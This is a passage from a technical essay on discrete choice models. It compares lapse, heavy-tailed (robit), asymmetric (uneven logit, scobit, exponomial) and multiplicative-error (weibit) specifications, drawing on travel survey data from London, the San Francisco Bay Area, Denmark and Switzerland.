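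Every choice in this calculation has normal noise, and the heavy tail comes entirely from the changing noise scale. One-off choices therefore can't show whether everyone is occasionally very erratic or a minority is erratic all the time.

### Lapses put a ceiling on certainty

In the lapse model, a person ignores the options with probability λ and otherwise follows an ordinary link function F. Half of the lapses land on A by luck, so

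$$P(A) = (1-\lambda)F(d) + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

However large the gap, this probability never exceeds 1 − λ/2.

Recording mistakes lead to nearly the same formula. Jerry Hausman, Jason Abrevaya and Fiona Scott-Morton studied them in a 1998 paper on misclassified outcomes. Suppose a choice of B goes into the records as A with probability $\alpha_0$, and a choice of A goes in as B with probability $\alpha_1$. The recorded share of A is then

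$$\alpha_0 + (1 - \alpha_0 - \alpha_1)F(d)$$

If both mistakes are equally common, this is the lapse model with λ equal to twice the mistake rate. A clerk who miscodes 1% of answers has the same effect on the data as respondents who answer at random 2% of the time.

The next table shows the chance of picking the worse option at three gaps. The probit, the logit and a robit with two degrees of freedom all give the same chance at a gap of 1. The last column adds 2% lapses to the logit.

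| Utility gap | Probit | Logit | Robit | Logit with 2% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| 6 | 0.011% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 | less than one in a billion | 0.005% | 0.90% | 1.0% |

At a gap of 10, the robit and the lapse model have almost the same error rate, although they describe different behaviour. They differ again at a gap of 20, where the robit's error rate drops to 0.23% while the lapse model's stays at 1%. Few data sets contain many choices with gaps that large, and the analyst would also have to know the gaps accurately to tell the models apart.

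### How one surprising choice affects the fit

A single surprising choice also influences the estimates more in some models than in others. When a person picks an option with a much lower estimated utility than its rival, shrinking the estimated gap raises the log-likelihood of that choice. The table shows how much it rises per unit of shrinkage for the same four curves.

| Utility gap | Probit | Logit | Robit | Logit with 2% lapses |
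|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.004 |

In the probit, a surprising choice's pull on the estimates keeps growing with the utility gap between the options, so a few bizarre answers can distort the estimates badly. In the logit, the pull levels off at 1, but expected choices pull the other way so weakly that one surprising choice at a gap of 10 offsets about 22,000 of them.

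A surprising choice has less influence on a robit model's estimates as the estimated utility gap grows, and almost none on a lapse model's when the gap is large. This is useful when the choice was a slip of the finger, but less so when the estimated gap was wrong, because the surprising choice was then evidence of the mistake.

An analyst who ignores lapses will also overestimate the noise, and the overestimate grows with the gap. Suppose the true noise scale is 1 and people lapse in 2% of choices. Fitting a plain logit gives a noise scale of 1.04 for choices with a gap of 2, 1.37 for a gap of 6, and 2.18 for a gap of 10. Lapses can therefore look like noise that increases with the gap.

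### Lapses in lottery experiments

David Harless and Colin Camerer's 1994 paper, *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, pooled 23 data sets containing several thousand lottery choices. In their model, each subject has a definite preference in every pair and reports the opposite with a constant probability. This amounts to a lapse model in which F is a step from 0 to 1 and the error rate is λ/2.

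The estimated error rate λ in such a model is likely to overstate inattention. A subject who finds two lotteries almost equally good may well answer differently the second time, and a model without any other noise counts this as an error.

Separating lapses from ordinary noise requires a model with both. In 2001, Peter Moffatt and Simon Peters published a paper on testing whether lapses exist at all. The standard test needs adjusting because λ can't be negative. If there are no lapses, the best estimate of λ in large samples is exactly zero about half the time. The usual threshold for a 5% test, a log-likelihood gain of 1.92, is therefore too strict, and the correct threshold is about 1.35.

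In 2002, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden fitted combined models to data from two samples of 46 subjects, each of whom faced 90 pairwise problems. In the best-fitting model, a subject's attitude to risk varied from one choice to the next, and the subject sometimes lapsed. Lapses became less frequent with experience.

In that model, only lapses can explain why someone picks a lottery when the alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Fluctuating attitudes to risk can't explain it, because every attitude the model allows favours the better lottery. Choices between such pairs are therefore especially informative about λ.

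Because lapses decline with practice, a lapse rate estimated from a subject's first ten choices probably overstates the rate in the last ten. If lapses caused most of the surprising choices in a data set, the apparent tails should become thinner as people gain experience.

### Travel in London

*Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors* (Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues, 2020) contains the most detailed test of heavy tails on observed choices. The models used 10,820 trips that 5,000 people reported in the London Travel Demand Survey between 2012 and 2015. People drove on 42.8% of the trips, took public transport on 37.8%, walked on 16.4% and cycled on 3.0%. An online directions service supplied travel times for the journeys they made and the alternatives.

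Krueger and colleagues compared a probit with two robits. One has a single ν, so a bad draw of q makes all the utility differences in that choice noisier. The other, which builds on a distribution from Jiang and Ding's *Robust Modeling Using Non-Elliptically Contoured Multivariate t Distributions* (2016), has a separate ν for each mode's comparison with driving. Krueger and colleagues tested the predictions on one held-out trip from each of another 1,250 people.

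| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood, training trips | Log-likelihood, held-out trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 23 | −8297.2 | −960.9 |
| Robit, one ν | 24 | −8101.3 | −955.3 |
| Robit, three ν's | 26 | −8092.8 | −953.9 |

One extra parameter improves the fit by 196 points, a very large gain by the usual standards. The estimate of ν is 2.13 (95% interval 1.79 to 2.66). Krueger and colleagues didn't fit a logit, which might have achieved some of that gain over the probit. But the whole interval for ν is well below seven, which suggests that the tails are heavier than the logistic curve's too.

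On the held-out trips, the gain is only 5.6 points. It would have been about 23 if the robit had done as well per trip as it did in training. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since one parameter can't overfit 10,820 trips by much. The models differ mainly on rare, surprising trips, and the 1,250 held-out trips may happen to include few of them. On those held-out trips, the robit raises the typical probability of the mode people chose by only about 0.4% of its value.

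The heavier tails hardly change the estimated value of time. The probit estimate for an hour of walking, cycling or waiting is £32.70 (interval £25.70 to £43.40), and the single-ν robit estimate is £37.20 (£28.80 to £50.90). For an hour in a vehicle, the estimates are £19.30 and £22.30. Any difference is small compared with the uncertainty, although overlapping intervals don't prove that the values are equal, particularly as both models use the same trips.

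A plausible reason for this is that the robit's weights on cost, time, transfers and traffic are all roughly twice the probit's (between 1.8 and 2.2 times). The two sets of weights aren't on exactly the same scale, but a factor common to all of them cancels out of a value of time.

Forecasts for cycling are more sensitive to the choice of model. If cycling became 10% faster, the probit predicts 9.4% more cycling, the single-ν robit 7.6% and the three-ν robit 10.3%. These differences would matter to a city deciding whether to build cycle lanes, though the predicted increase falls and then rises as the tails become more flexible. If walking became 10% faster, the probit predicts 0.2% less cycling and the three-ν robit 2.7% less.

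In the three-ν robit, the tails are heaviest for cycling against driving, where ν is 1.40, not far from the Cauchy. It is 4.7 for walking against driving and 17.6 for public transport against driving. The interval for public transport runs from 6.0 to 36.8, which is compatible with both a logistic and a normal curve. Public transport and driving together account for about 81% of the trips. But the evidence that the tails differ is weaker than the evidence that some tail is heavy, because the two additional ν's improve the fit by only 8.5 points.

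### Evidence from other studies

Dubey and colleagues built the first robit for more than two options. They simulated data with t errors with two degrees of freedom, then fitted the model with normal errors and with t errors. The average bias in the parameters was 89% with normal errors and 12% with t errors. When they simulated data with twelve degrees of freedom, the biases were 14% and 11%, so wrongly assuming normal errors adds little bias when the tails are only slightly heavy.

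The 89% figure probably exaggerates the problem for choice data. The simulated model predicts both how far people commute and what kind of neighbourhood they choose, and both outcomes have heavy-tailed errors. Some of the bias may come from the commutes, because distances can take extreme values, unlike a choice among five neighbourhoods.

Dubey and colleagues also surveyed 1,542 people in Philadelphia about replacing a car. Each person made eight choices between an electric car, a petrol car and no replacement. The estimates of what people would pay differed more between t and normal errors than they did in London. For a car with a range of 150 miles, people would pay $212 for an extra mile of range under t errors and $153 under normal errors. To shorten charging by an hour, they would pay $96 under t errors and $60 under normal errors.

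Dubey and colleagues' model lets ν differ between demographic groups, and they interpret a low ν as a sign that people are certain of their choices. This is doubtful because, with the scale parameter fixed, a low ν flattens the choice curve, as one would expect from noisier people. Since the model doesn't let the noise scale vary separately between groups, differences in scale may show up as differences in ν.

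According to Krueger and colleagues, two other studies support the same conclusion. Benoit, Van Aelst and Van den Poel (2016) gave utility differences a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution and found that the resulting model was less sensitive to outliers than the probit, in both simulated and real data. The model can't estimate how heavy the tails are, because the Laplace has no parameter for their weight. Peyhardi (2020) fitted robits with a range of values for ν and found that they can help to reveal artificial features in the design of choice surveys. When researchers measure human noise with invented options, part of a heavy tail may therefore come from the questionnaire.

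### Missing variables and rare options

Unmeasured differences in taste could also explain the London results, because they can make the tail look heavy even when nobody's noise is heavy-tailed. Krueger and colleagues' utility formula covers cost, travel time, transfers, traffic, sex, age, season and household cars, but not whether the traveller owns a bicycle or enjoys riding one. Suppose 5% of people are keen cyclists who prefer cycling to driving by 1 unit on a short trip, while everyone else prefers driving by 6. If everyone's choices follow a logit, 3.9% of people cycle. On a longer trip, where driving is worth 3 units more to everyone, 0.61% cycle, but a single logit fitted to the short trip would predict 0.20%.

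The estimates for cycling partly fit this pattern. In the probit, the error in comparing cycling with driving has by far the largest variance of the three comparisons, 1.94 out of a total that the model fixes at 3. In the three-ν robit, the corresponding figure is the smallest of the three, at 0.22, but the tail is the heaviest. So in the robit most cycling errors are small and a few are huge, which is roughly what one would see if most people never considered cycling and a few always did.

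Some of the robit's 196-point gain may come from differences in taste between people. Letting tastes vary, as the mixed logit does, would partly test this, but Krueger and colleagues leave it to future research.

In Philadelphia, the advantage of t errors came almost entirely from the 4% of answers in which people chose no replacement car. The t model gave those choices a probability about 15% higher on average than the normal model did, though the normal model did better for some groups. When people chose either of the two kinds of car, the models did nearly equally well.

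Dubey and colleagues illustrate this advantage with a high-income commuter who isn't a student. The systematic utility of driving exceeds that of cycling by 2.4, and the probit gives cycling a 1% chance. A robit with 0.1 degrees of freedom gives it 38%. They count this as an improvement because the robit better predicts the choices of people who cycle, but it is much worse at predicting the choices of people who drive. If only 1% of such commuters cycle, the robit's forecast is far too high. With utilities fixed, heavy tails always raise the probability of unlikely options, so a model should get credit only if its probabilities are right across the whole group.

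Rare options also make it hard to tell a heavy tail from an asymmetric choice curve. About 325 of the London training trips were by bicycle, and nearly all the information about them comes from the side of the curve where cycling is unlikely. A curve that approaches zero slowly on that side alone could fit those trips just as well as a curve with two heavy tails.

Krueger and colleagues also raise the possibility that some trips were misreported. The travel times are uncertain too, since the directions service can only estimate how long a journey would have taken. If a traveller knew that a station was closed and the analyst didn't, the traveller's choice would look erratic.

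The London data contain about two trips per person, so an analyst could check whether choices with low predicted probability cluster in the same people. Keen cyclists should make such choices repeatedly, whereas slips and recording mistakes should mostly occur once. The check would need trips from different days, because someone who cycles to work in the morning usually has to bring the bicycle home.

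## Are choice curves asymmetric?

A choice curve is asymmetric if the probability of choosing an option falls from 50% at a different rate than it rises. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to cycle or drive. If shortening the ride by ten minutes raises the chance of cycling to 60%, but lengthening it by ten minutes lowers the chance to 25%, the curve is asymmetric. Models that allow asymmetry have often predicted choices better than the logit. However, with most of these models, researchers can't determine whether the asymmetry comes from skewed errors or from nonlinear systematic utility.

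### Why logit and probit are symmetric

When two options have errors from the same distribution, any skew cancels in the difference between them. Starting from a 50% choice probability, an improvement and an equal deterioration therefore move the probability by the same amount. The logit keeps this symmetry with more than two options, because comparing one option with the best of its rivals still gives a logistic curve.

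Brathwaite and Walker also describe the simple probit, which has independent normal errors with equal spreads, as symmetric. This is exactly true only for choices between two options, because the larger of two normal errors is slightly skewed. But with two equally good rivals, the rise and the fall differ by less than half a percentage point.

### Bending V inside the logit formula

Brathwaite and Walker make the logit asymmetric by replacing V with a function of V:

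$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\tau_i + S(V_i,\gamma_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau_j + S(V_j,\gamma_j)}}$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a constant for option i, $\gamma_i$ controls the shape of its curve, and S always increases with V. If S is curved, raising V from the 50% point changes S, and therefore the probability, by a different amount than lowering V by the same distance.

They built four models of this kind. Two of them, the clog-log and the scobit, extend older models of yes-or-no outcomes to longer menus. The other two, the uneven logit and the asymmetric logit, come from loss functions that penalise wrong predictions differently for the two outcomes. In the uneven logit,

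$$S(V,\gamma) = \ln(1+e^{V}) - \ln(1+e^{-\gamma V})$$

When γ is 1, S equals V and the model is an ordinary logit. For other values of γ, S rises by about one per unit of V when V is well above zero, and by about γ per unit when V is well below zero. The table shows the chance of choosing an option over a rival with a V of 0 when both constants are zero.

| V of the option | γ = 1/3 | γ = 1 (logit) | γ = 3 |
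|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 17.5% | 1.8% | 0.0006% |
| −2 | 27.8% | 11.9% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

With γ at 1/3, the curve looks heavy-tailed on the left and almost logistic on the right. A curve like this could explain the London cycling trips without a heavy tail on both sides.

### Commuting in the San Francisco Bay Area

Brathwaite and Walker tested the four models on 4,004 journeys to work or school from a 2012 travel diary survey. Commuters had up to eight ways to travel. They drove alone on 43% of the journeys and cycled on 5%. Brathwaite and Walker thought this kind of imbalance might come from an asymmetric curve, on which the probability of a rare option drops quickly from 50% but climbs slowly. They also pointed out that a symmetric curve with low utilities for the rare options would explain it.

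They fitted each model to the whole sample, then repeated the exercise ten times with a different tenth of the data held out.

| Model | Log-likelihood, all journeys | Average log-likelihood, held-out tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven logit | −4,868.4 | −490.1 |
| Scobit | −4,902.8 | −494.0 |
| Asymmetric logit | −4,941.0 | −498.4 |
| Logit | −5,073.4 | −510.3 |
| Clog-log | −5,116.1 | −514.6 |

The uneven logit gains 205 points over the logit in the full sample. Its gains on the ten held-out parts total about 202, so overfitting explains very little of the improvement. It raises the typical probability of the option people chose by about 5% of its value, compared with 0.4% for the heavy-tailed model on held-out trips in London. The clog-log, which has a fixed asymmetric shape, does worse than the logit, so asymmetry helps only if the curve is skewed in the right way.

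Journeys made by bicycle account for less than one point of the uneven logit's 205-point gain in log-likelihood, while about 164 points come from people who drove alone or shared a car. For bicycles, the estimated γ is about 1.3, which isn't statistically distinguishable from the symmetric value of 1. A better model of cycling could also improve the fit for non-cyclists by giving them a lower chance of cycling, but these results are weak support for the idea that rare options have asymmetric curves.

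The estimates for cars look more like diminishing returns. All three car options have a γ above 16,000, and the weights on their features are tiny, which leaves V very close to zero. The first term of S is then almost constant, so

$$S \approx \ln 2 - \ln(1+e^{-\gamma V})$$

When driving is slow or expensive, an extra minute lowers S by up to 0.073 for people driving alone, 0.096 for two sharing a car and 0.117 for three or more, compared with 0.076 in the logit. When driving is already quick and cheap, an extra minute lowers S much less. This seems a reasonable description of how people value a short drive, and it doesn't require anything unusual about their errors.

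The individual estimates of γ are also imprecise. None of the eight in the uneven logit differs significantly from 1, even though together they greatly improve the fit. Brathwaite and Walker found that the shape parameters and the constants were highly correlated, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other.

Missing variables may also matter. In the logit, cost per mile has 18 times as much weight for a car with three or more people as for driving alone. Brathwaite and Walker infer that an unmeasured variable affects how people respond to the cost of each option. For example, a parent driving two children to school probably isn't comparing the cost per mile with that of driving alone.

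### Tolls and free transit passes

They first examined a toll for driving into downtown San Francisco. At a proposed $3 per crossing, the logit and the three flexible asymmetric models all predict that the car share of the affected journeys would fall by about 31–35%. A planner who only wanted to know how much traffic the toll would remove could use any of them.

The models' predictions differ more for individuals. For commuters who would drive to a station and continue by public transport, the logit's predictions support adding parking in San Francisco, while those of the asymmetric models support adding it in the East Bay. The difference could matter because land is cheaper in the East Bay. But only about 60 journeys in the sample (1.5%) were of this kind, which is very little data for deciding where to build car parks.

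The second policy was a marketing campaign that gives free transit passes to people who might switch. With a budget of $5,000, choosing the recipients with the logit costs $770 per expected new rider. The scobit lowers this to $731 and the uneven logit to $719. The differences shrink with larger budgets because the campaign can reach most of the promising people whichever model it uses.

The campaign was hypothetical, so Brathwaite and Walker used the uneven logit's predictions as the true response to the passes, which gives that model an advantage in the comparison. The asymmetric logit fit much better overall than the ordinary logit but did worse here because it was slightly worse at predicting who walks to and from public transport.

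### Voters and Danish passengers

The binary scobit is older than the Bay Area study. Jonathan Nagler introduced it for decisions such as whether to vote. In the form that Brathwaite and Walker use, the probability of voting is

$$P(\text{vote}) = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-V})^{\gamma}}$$

When γ is 1, this is the logit, and a small change in V has its largest effect on people who have a 50% chance of voting. For other values of γ, the most responsive people are those whose chance of voting is

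$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Under the scobit, the most responsive people are those with a 44% chance of voting when γ is 2 and a 58% chance when γ is 0.5. As γ grows, this percentage falls toward 37% but never goes lower, so even the scobit can't describe a population in which people with a 20% chance of voting are the most responsive.

*Scobit* (Nagler, 1994) found that the people most responsive to changes in the explanatory variables had less than a 50% chance of voting. If this is right, a turnout campaign that used a logit to choose its targets would pick people somewhat more likely to vote than those who respond most. But the result depends on how the model turns characteristics such as education into V. If an extra year of schooling changes V more for people with little education, a symmetric curve could produce a similar pattern.

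Few analysts seem to have adopted the scobit. A University of Notre Dame teaching note, *Alternatives to Logistic Regression (Brief Overview)*, describes it as hard to get working. The note's author had never seen anyone use it outside the original article, but Brathwaite and Walker cite several later applications in transport and finance.

Li (2011), in *The Multinomial Logit Model Revisited*, approximated S with seven smooth, overlapping pieces instead of choosing a formula for it, and estimated the weight of each piece from the data. The data came from a Danish survey in which people chose between two train journeys or two bus journeys that differed in price, number of changes and four kinds of travel time. Li used one choice from each of 100 train passengers and 100 bus passengers.

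| Model | Log-likelihood, train | Log-likelihood, bus |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | −54.8 | −52.2 |
| Logarithmic S | −57.2 | −52.5 |
| S without a fixed form | −34.4 | −52.5 |

For the bus passengers, the estimated curve was close to a straight line, so the logit was good enough. For the train passengers, it was nearly flat in the middle and steep at both ends. They apparently cared little about changes to an average journey but a lot about changes to a very good or very bad one. This curve departs from the logit but isn't lopsided, because it is steep on both sides.

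The 20-point gain for trains is large for 100 choices, even after a penalty for the model's flexibility. But Li didn't test the curve on other passengers, and it's hard to see why train passengers would behave this way when bus passengers don't. The survey contains many more choices than he used, so someone could check whether the rest show the same shape.

### Skewed errors on longer menus

The models so far transform V nonlinearly. Another approach leaves V unchanged and uses skewed errors, which make the curve asymmetric when there are at least three options. A simple example is the exponomial model, in which an option's utility is its highest possible value, V, minus an exponentially distributed error, so unmeasured features can only make the option worse.

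Suppose option A has utility v before its error and two rivals have 0. The better rival is the one with the smaller error, and the smaller of two exponential errors is again exponential, with half the mean. Comparing A's error with it gives

$$P(A) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{3}e^{2v}, & v < 0 \\ 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e^{-v}, & v \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The probability reaches 50% when v is 0.29. Raising v by 1 from there increases the probability by 32 points to 82%, while lowering it by 1 reduces the probability by 42 points to 8%. Brathwaite and Walker call the exponomial curve symmetric, but they plotted it only for pairs.

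Alptekinoglu and Semple (2015), in *The Exponomial Choice Model*, showed that the model is easy to estimate because every local maximum of its log-likelihood is a global maximum, and they demonstrated this on real data. Their main interest was pricing. A shop that maximises profit adds the same markup to every product under the logit, but under the exponomial model it adds a larger markup to products with higher expected utility.

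A later study, *The Exponomial Choice Model for Assortment Optimization*, found that the exponomial model can predict choices better than the logit on several real data sets. The size of the improvement depends on how large the choice probabilities are and how evenly they are spread. In partly simulated data, using the exponomial model to decide which products to stock raised revenue by 3–4% on average.

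Mirror-image Gumbel errors, which also have a long left tail, have fitted choice data well too. Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, compared them with Gumbel errors on six data sets from econometrics textbooks and well-known papers. The mirror-image errors fitted better on all six, and better than independent normal errors on five. Carson and colleagues suggest that people with such errors look for reasons to reject options, as when a shopper tries on a promising pair of shoes and finds they pinch.

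They illustrate the consequences with five pairs of shoes whose systematic utilities range from 0.25 to 2. Gumbel errors give the least attractive pair 7.6% of sales and the most attractive 43.7%. With left-skewed errors, the shares are 3.2% and 52.7%. A company that wrongly assumed Gumbel errors could therefore forecast more than twice the true demand for a weak new product.

The evidence for skew is more mixed when a model estimates it separately for each brand. In *A Multinomial Probit Model for Asymmetric Choice Responses*, Looi, Loaiza-Maya and Nibbering (2026) added skewness parameters to a probit and fitted it to 2,657 purchases of laundry detergent and 4,956 of ketchup. They found clear skew for EraPlus among the detergents and Del Monte among the ketchups, but little for most other brands. At EraPlus's average price, the skewed model predicts a larger loss of sales from a price rise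 than the ordinary probit does.

The skewed model predicts held-out purchases only very slightly better. The probability it typically assigns to the brand people chose rises by about 0.3% of its value for detergent and 0.06% for ketchup. Most of the gains in overall fit are statistically significant, but Looi and colleagues tested them across 300 heavily overlapping random splits of the same purchases, so the tests probably exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

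### Skewed errors or curved utility?

The Bay Area results are open to a serious objection as evidence about noise, because every model that replaces V with S(V, γ) is still an ordinary logit with systematic utility τ + S(V, γ). On this reading, the data show only that utility isn't linear in time, cost and the other features.

Brathwaite and Walker reply that it may be wrong to treat S as a new utility, because infinitely many combinations of utility and error lead to the same formula. In some of them, the errors multiply utility instead of adding to it. They are right, but for the same reason their results can't be evidence that errors are skewed rather than that utility is curved. I think curved utility is the more natural explanation for the Bay Area results, because the estimates for cars closely resemble diminishing returns.

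Brathwaite and Walker compared their models only with a logit that was linear in time, cost and household size. A useful further comparison would be with a logit in which each of these features has its own curve. If that logit predicted held-out journeys equally well, there would be no reason to introduce a special choice curve. If it did worse, the next explanations to test would be missing variables and correlated errors.

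In the models with skewed errors, adding a third option can change the odds between the first two. In the earlier example with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, people with mirror-image Gumbel errors choose A over B by 2.7 to one when only those two are available, and by 3.2 to one when C is also available. A curved utility in a logit cannot reproduce this change, because the odds stay the same whatever the shape of S, as long as S depends only on an option's own features.

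Correlated errors can also change the odds, as McFadden's example of the bicycles and pony shows, so a change in the odds alone doesn't prove that the errors are skewed. Looi and colleagues allow for correlation, but they use a straight-line function of log price. They acknowledge that a more flexible function could also produce asymmetric responses, and that their model can't identify the behaviour behind the asymmetry. For example, shoppers may react more strongly to a price above the one they remember than to a price below it. That would put a kink in utility at the remembered price, even if the errors were symmetric.

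### What asymmetry would mean without labels

Almost all of this evidence comes from options with labels, such as "bicycle", "vote" or "EraPlus". Labels allow the analyst to give each option its own constant, curve or error distribution. When two options are unlabelled, such as flats called A and B in random order, the analyst has no basis for treating them differently. If a flat with a utility advantage of d is chosen 70% of the time, its rival, with an advantage of −d, is chosen the other 30%. Any curve that depends only on the utility gap is therefore symmetric, however people make the choice.

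Li's passengers are the exception because they chose between two trains or two buses. He therefore used the same S for both options, which meant that only the utility of a journey could be nonlinear.

Choices between unlabelled options can still be asymmetric on a scale that the analyst measures separately from the choices, such as money. Suppose people are evenly divided between two flats. Cutting the rent of one by $100 raises its share to 65%, while raising the rent by $100 lowers its share to 25%, so the response to rent is asymmetric. But if people choose the cheaper version of that flat over the more expensive one about 85% of the time, a logit with a curved utility for rent explains all three results.

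If that share were far from 85%, the logistic link or the assumption of equal noise would be wrong, but the result wouldn't show that the errors are skewed. To show skew, a researcher would have to measure the utility gaps with pairs of flats and then offer three or more flats at once. If the flats are different enough for their errors to be independent, left-skewed errors should give the best flat a larger share than the logit predicts from the pairs.

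## Does noise grow with the size of what is compared?

In travel data, noise usually grows with the size of what is compared. People choose less consistently over a ten-minute difference on a three-hour journey than over the same difference on a short one. Models that allow for this often fit much better than the ordinary logit, but in some Swiss data they fit no better. The noise scale also differs between modes of transport, and these differences don't simply follow the cost of the trip.

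### Multiplying by the error

The logit adds an error with the same spread to every option. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2007), in *Circumventing the problem of the scale*, multiply systematic utility by the error instead:

$$U = \mu V \varepsilon$$

Here V is negative because a trip takes time and money. The error ε is always positive, and the scale μ may differ from person to person. Since μ multiplies all of a person's options equally, it never affects which one ranks highest.

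Let C = −V be the cost of a trip, including the time converted into money. The person picks A if $C_A\varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $C_B\varepsilon_B$. Taking logarithms doesn't change which side is smaller, so this is the same as

$$-\ln C_A - \ln \varepsilon_A > -\ln C_B - \ln \varepsilon_B$$

The errors are now added again, but to −ln C instead of −C. If −ln ε is a Gumbel error divided by a constant λ, multiplying both sides by λ gives an ordinary logit with a systematic utility of −λ ln(−V). For a pair of trips, it simplifies to

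$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + (C_A/C_B)^{\lambda}}$$

The choice probability depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged, whereas in an additive logit doubling both would double the utility gap.

Transport researchers call this model the weibit because its error ε has a Weibull distribution. Castillo, Menéndez and colleagues had derived it in *Closed form expressions for choice probabilities in the Weibull case* (2008) by assuming that trip costs follow a Weibull distribution. They did so because they thought it highly disputable that all options have the same variance.

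When two trips have nearly the same cost C, the weibit behaves like a logit with a noise scale of C/λ, so the noise is proportional to the cost. As with the floor space of flats, we can't tell from choices alone whether the noise grows with the cost or stays constant while the person minds each extra minute less on a longer trip.

Fosgerau and Bierlaire present the freedom to give μ any distribution as an advantage. But λ is the same for everyone, so the model still assumes that careful and careless travellers make equally large percentage errors.

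### Ten minutes on a short trip and a long one

Fosgerau and Bierlaire estimate λ at 5.37 for Danish train passengers, which makes the standard deviation of the error about 21% of a trip's cost. The next table applies this estimate to pairs of trips that differ by ten minutes, counting only travel time as a cost. The additive logit's noise scale is set to match the weibit on the shortest trip.

| Faster trip | Slower trip | Additive logit, faster trip chosen | Weibit, faster trip chosen |
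|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 90% | 90% |
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 90% | 70% |
| 180 minutes | 190 minutes | 90% | 57% |

In the weibit, 90% of people would choose a three-hour trip if the alternative took four and a half hours. An analyst can imitate this by fitting a separate additive logit to each band of trip lengths, whereas the weibit uses a single λ for all of them.

### Danish train, bus and car trips

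Fosgerau and Bierlaire tested the model on a Danish survey about the value of travel time. Each respondent chose between two unlabelled versions of a trip by the same mode. For train passengers, the versions differed in price, time on board, number of changes, time between departures, waiting time and travel time to and from the station.

Three models were each fitted in additive and multiplicative form. In the simplest, everyone has the same tastes. In the second, the value of time varies from person to person, and in the third it also depends on income.

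| Choices | Tastes in the model | Additive log-likelihood | Multiplicative log-likelihood | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train (3,455) | Same for everyone | −1,970.85 | −1,799.09 | 171.76 |
| | Vary | −1,924.39 | −1,698.94 | 225.45 |
| | Vary, with income | −1,914.12 | −1,674.67 | 239.45 |
| Bus (7,751) | Same for everyone | −4,255.55 | −3,958.35 | 297.20 |
| | Vary | −4,134.56 | −3,817.49 | 317.07 |
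| | Vary, with income | −4,124.21 | −3,804.90 | 319.31 |
| Car (8,589) | Same for everyone | −5,070.42 | −4,304.01 | 766.41 |
| | Vary | −4,667.05 | −3,808.22 | 858.83 |
| | Vary, with income | −4,620.56 | −3,761.57 | 858.99 |

These gains are very large, especially since the multiplicative form adds no parameters. For car drivers, the simplest additive model improves on coin tosses by 883 points, and the simplest multiplicative model by 1,649. The multiplicative form raises the typical probability of the option drivers chose by about 9% in relative terms.

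In all three groups, the simplest multiplicative model also beats the most elaborate additive one. Among car drivers it is ahead by 317 points, even though it includes no differences in taste between people. Letting tastes vary doesn't reduce the gain from the multiplicative form, so differences in the value of time don't seem to explain that gain.

The form of the error also affects the estimated tastes. In the simplest additive model for trains, passengers would accept about 23 extra minutes on board to avoid a change, compared with only 7 in the multiplicative model. When the models allow tastes to vary, the figures are 18 and 9 minutes, which is still a big difference for a railway deciding whether to run direct trains. Heavy tails had much less effect on the estimated value of time in London.

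Some of the improvement may come from the survey format. Fosgerau and Bierlaire suggest that respondents who see numbers on a page judge them relative to each other. Someone comparing "190 minutes" with "180 minutes" on a form may consider the difference small, but might care more about those ten minutes when standing on a station platform.

### Swiss rail and Swissmetro

The multiplicative form does less well on Swiss data. In 3,501 choices between rail journeys, the simplest model fits slightly worse with multiplicative errors (log-likelihood −1,676.0) than with additive ones (−1,668.1). When the value of time varies between people, the multiplicative form fits better by 26 log-likelihood points, a small gain compared with those in the Danish data.

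Another Swiss survey asked people to choose between the train, the car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train. Fosgerau and Bierlaire fitted 16 variants of their model, made by including or leaving out each of four features:

- constants that depend on the traveller's sex, rail pass and trip purpose
- an extra normal error for each mode
- travel-time weights that depend on the same three characteristics
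- weights on travel time and frequency that vary randomly between people

The multiplicative form fits better in 10 of the 16 variants. It fits 200 points better in the simplest variant but 31 points worse in the one with all four features.

The six cases where the multiplicative form fits worse are all in the eight variants where the weight on travel time depends on the traveller's characteristics. In the other eight, it always fits better. The two forms also fit more similarly when the model includes random differences in taste. In the eight variants that include them, the log-likelihoods differ by at most 32 points. In the variants that don't, the largest difference is 297 points and the next largest is 252.

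The multiplicative form's 297-point loss is probably due to a failure of the fitting procedure. The variant tested has a log-likelihood of −3,872.1, but a simpler version of the same model reaches −3,599.8. Extra parameters can't lower the best achievable fit, so the true loss is at most about 25 points and may be zero.

In the Swissmetro data, taste differences matter much more than the form of the error. Starting from the simplest additive model, random tastes add 1,561 points and multiplicative errors add 200. For Danish drivers, random tastes add 403 and multiplicative errors add 766. One plausible reason for this difference is that the Danish respondents compared two versions of the same drive, while the Swiss respondents chose between modes of transport, and people often have strong and lasting preferences about those.

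Fosgerau and Bierlaire say they reported every result they obtained and chose the data sets only because they were available. This makes the mixed results more informative than a single success would be. They recommend testing the multiplicative form without assuming that it will fit better.

The form also has practical drawbacks. The analyst must know in advance that V is negative, which is reasonable for the cost of a trip but not for a product that some people would pay to avoid. The logit's simple formula for travellers' benefit from an improvement no longer applies, so the analyst has to calculate the benefit numerically.

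### Cyclists in Copenhagen

Routes people actually rode can show whether the pattern depends on reading numbers in a survey. Cazor, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A closed-form bounded route choice model accounting for heteroscedasticity*, studied cyclists' routes in Greater Copenhagen. They measured each route by its length, with additions for climbing, rough surfaces, riding against the permitted direction and stretches without a cycle path.

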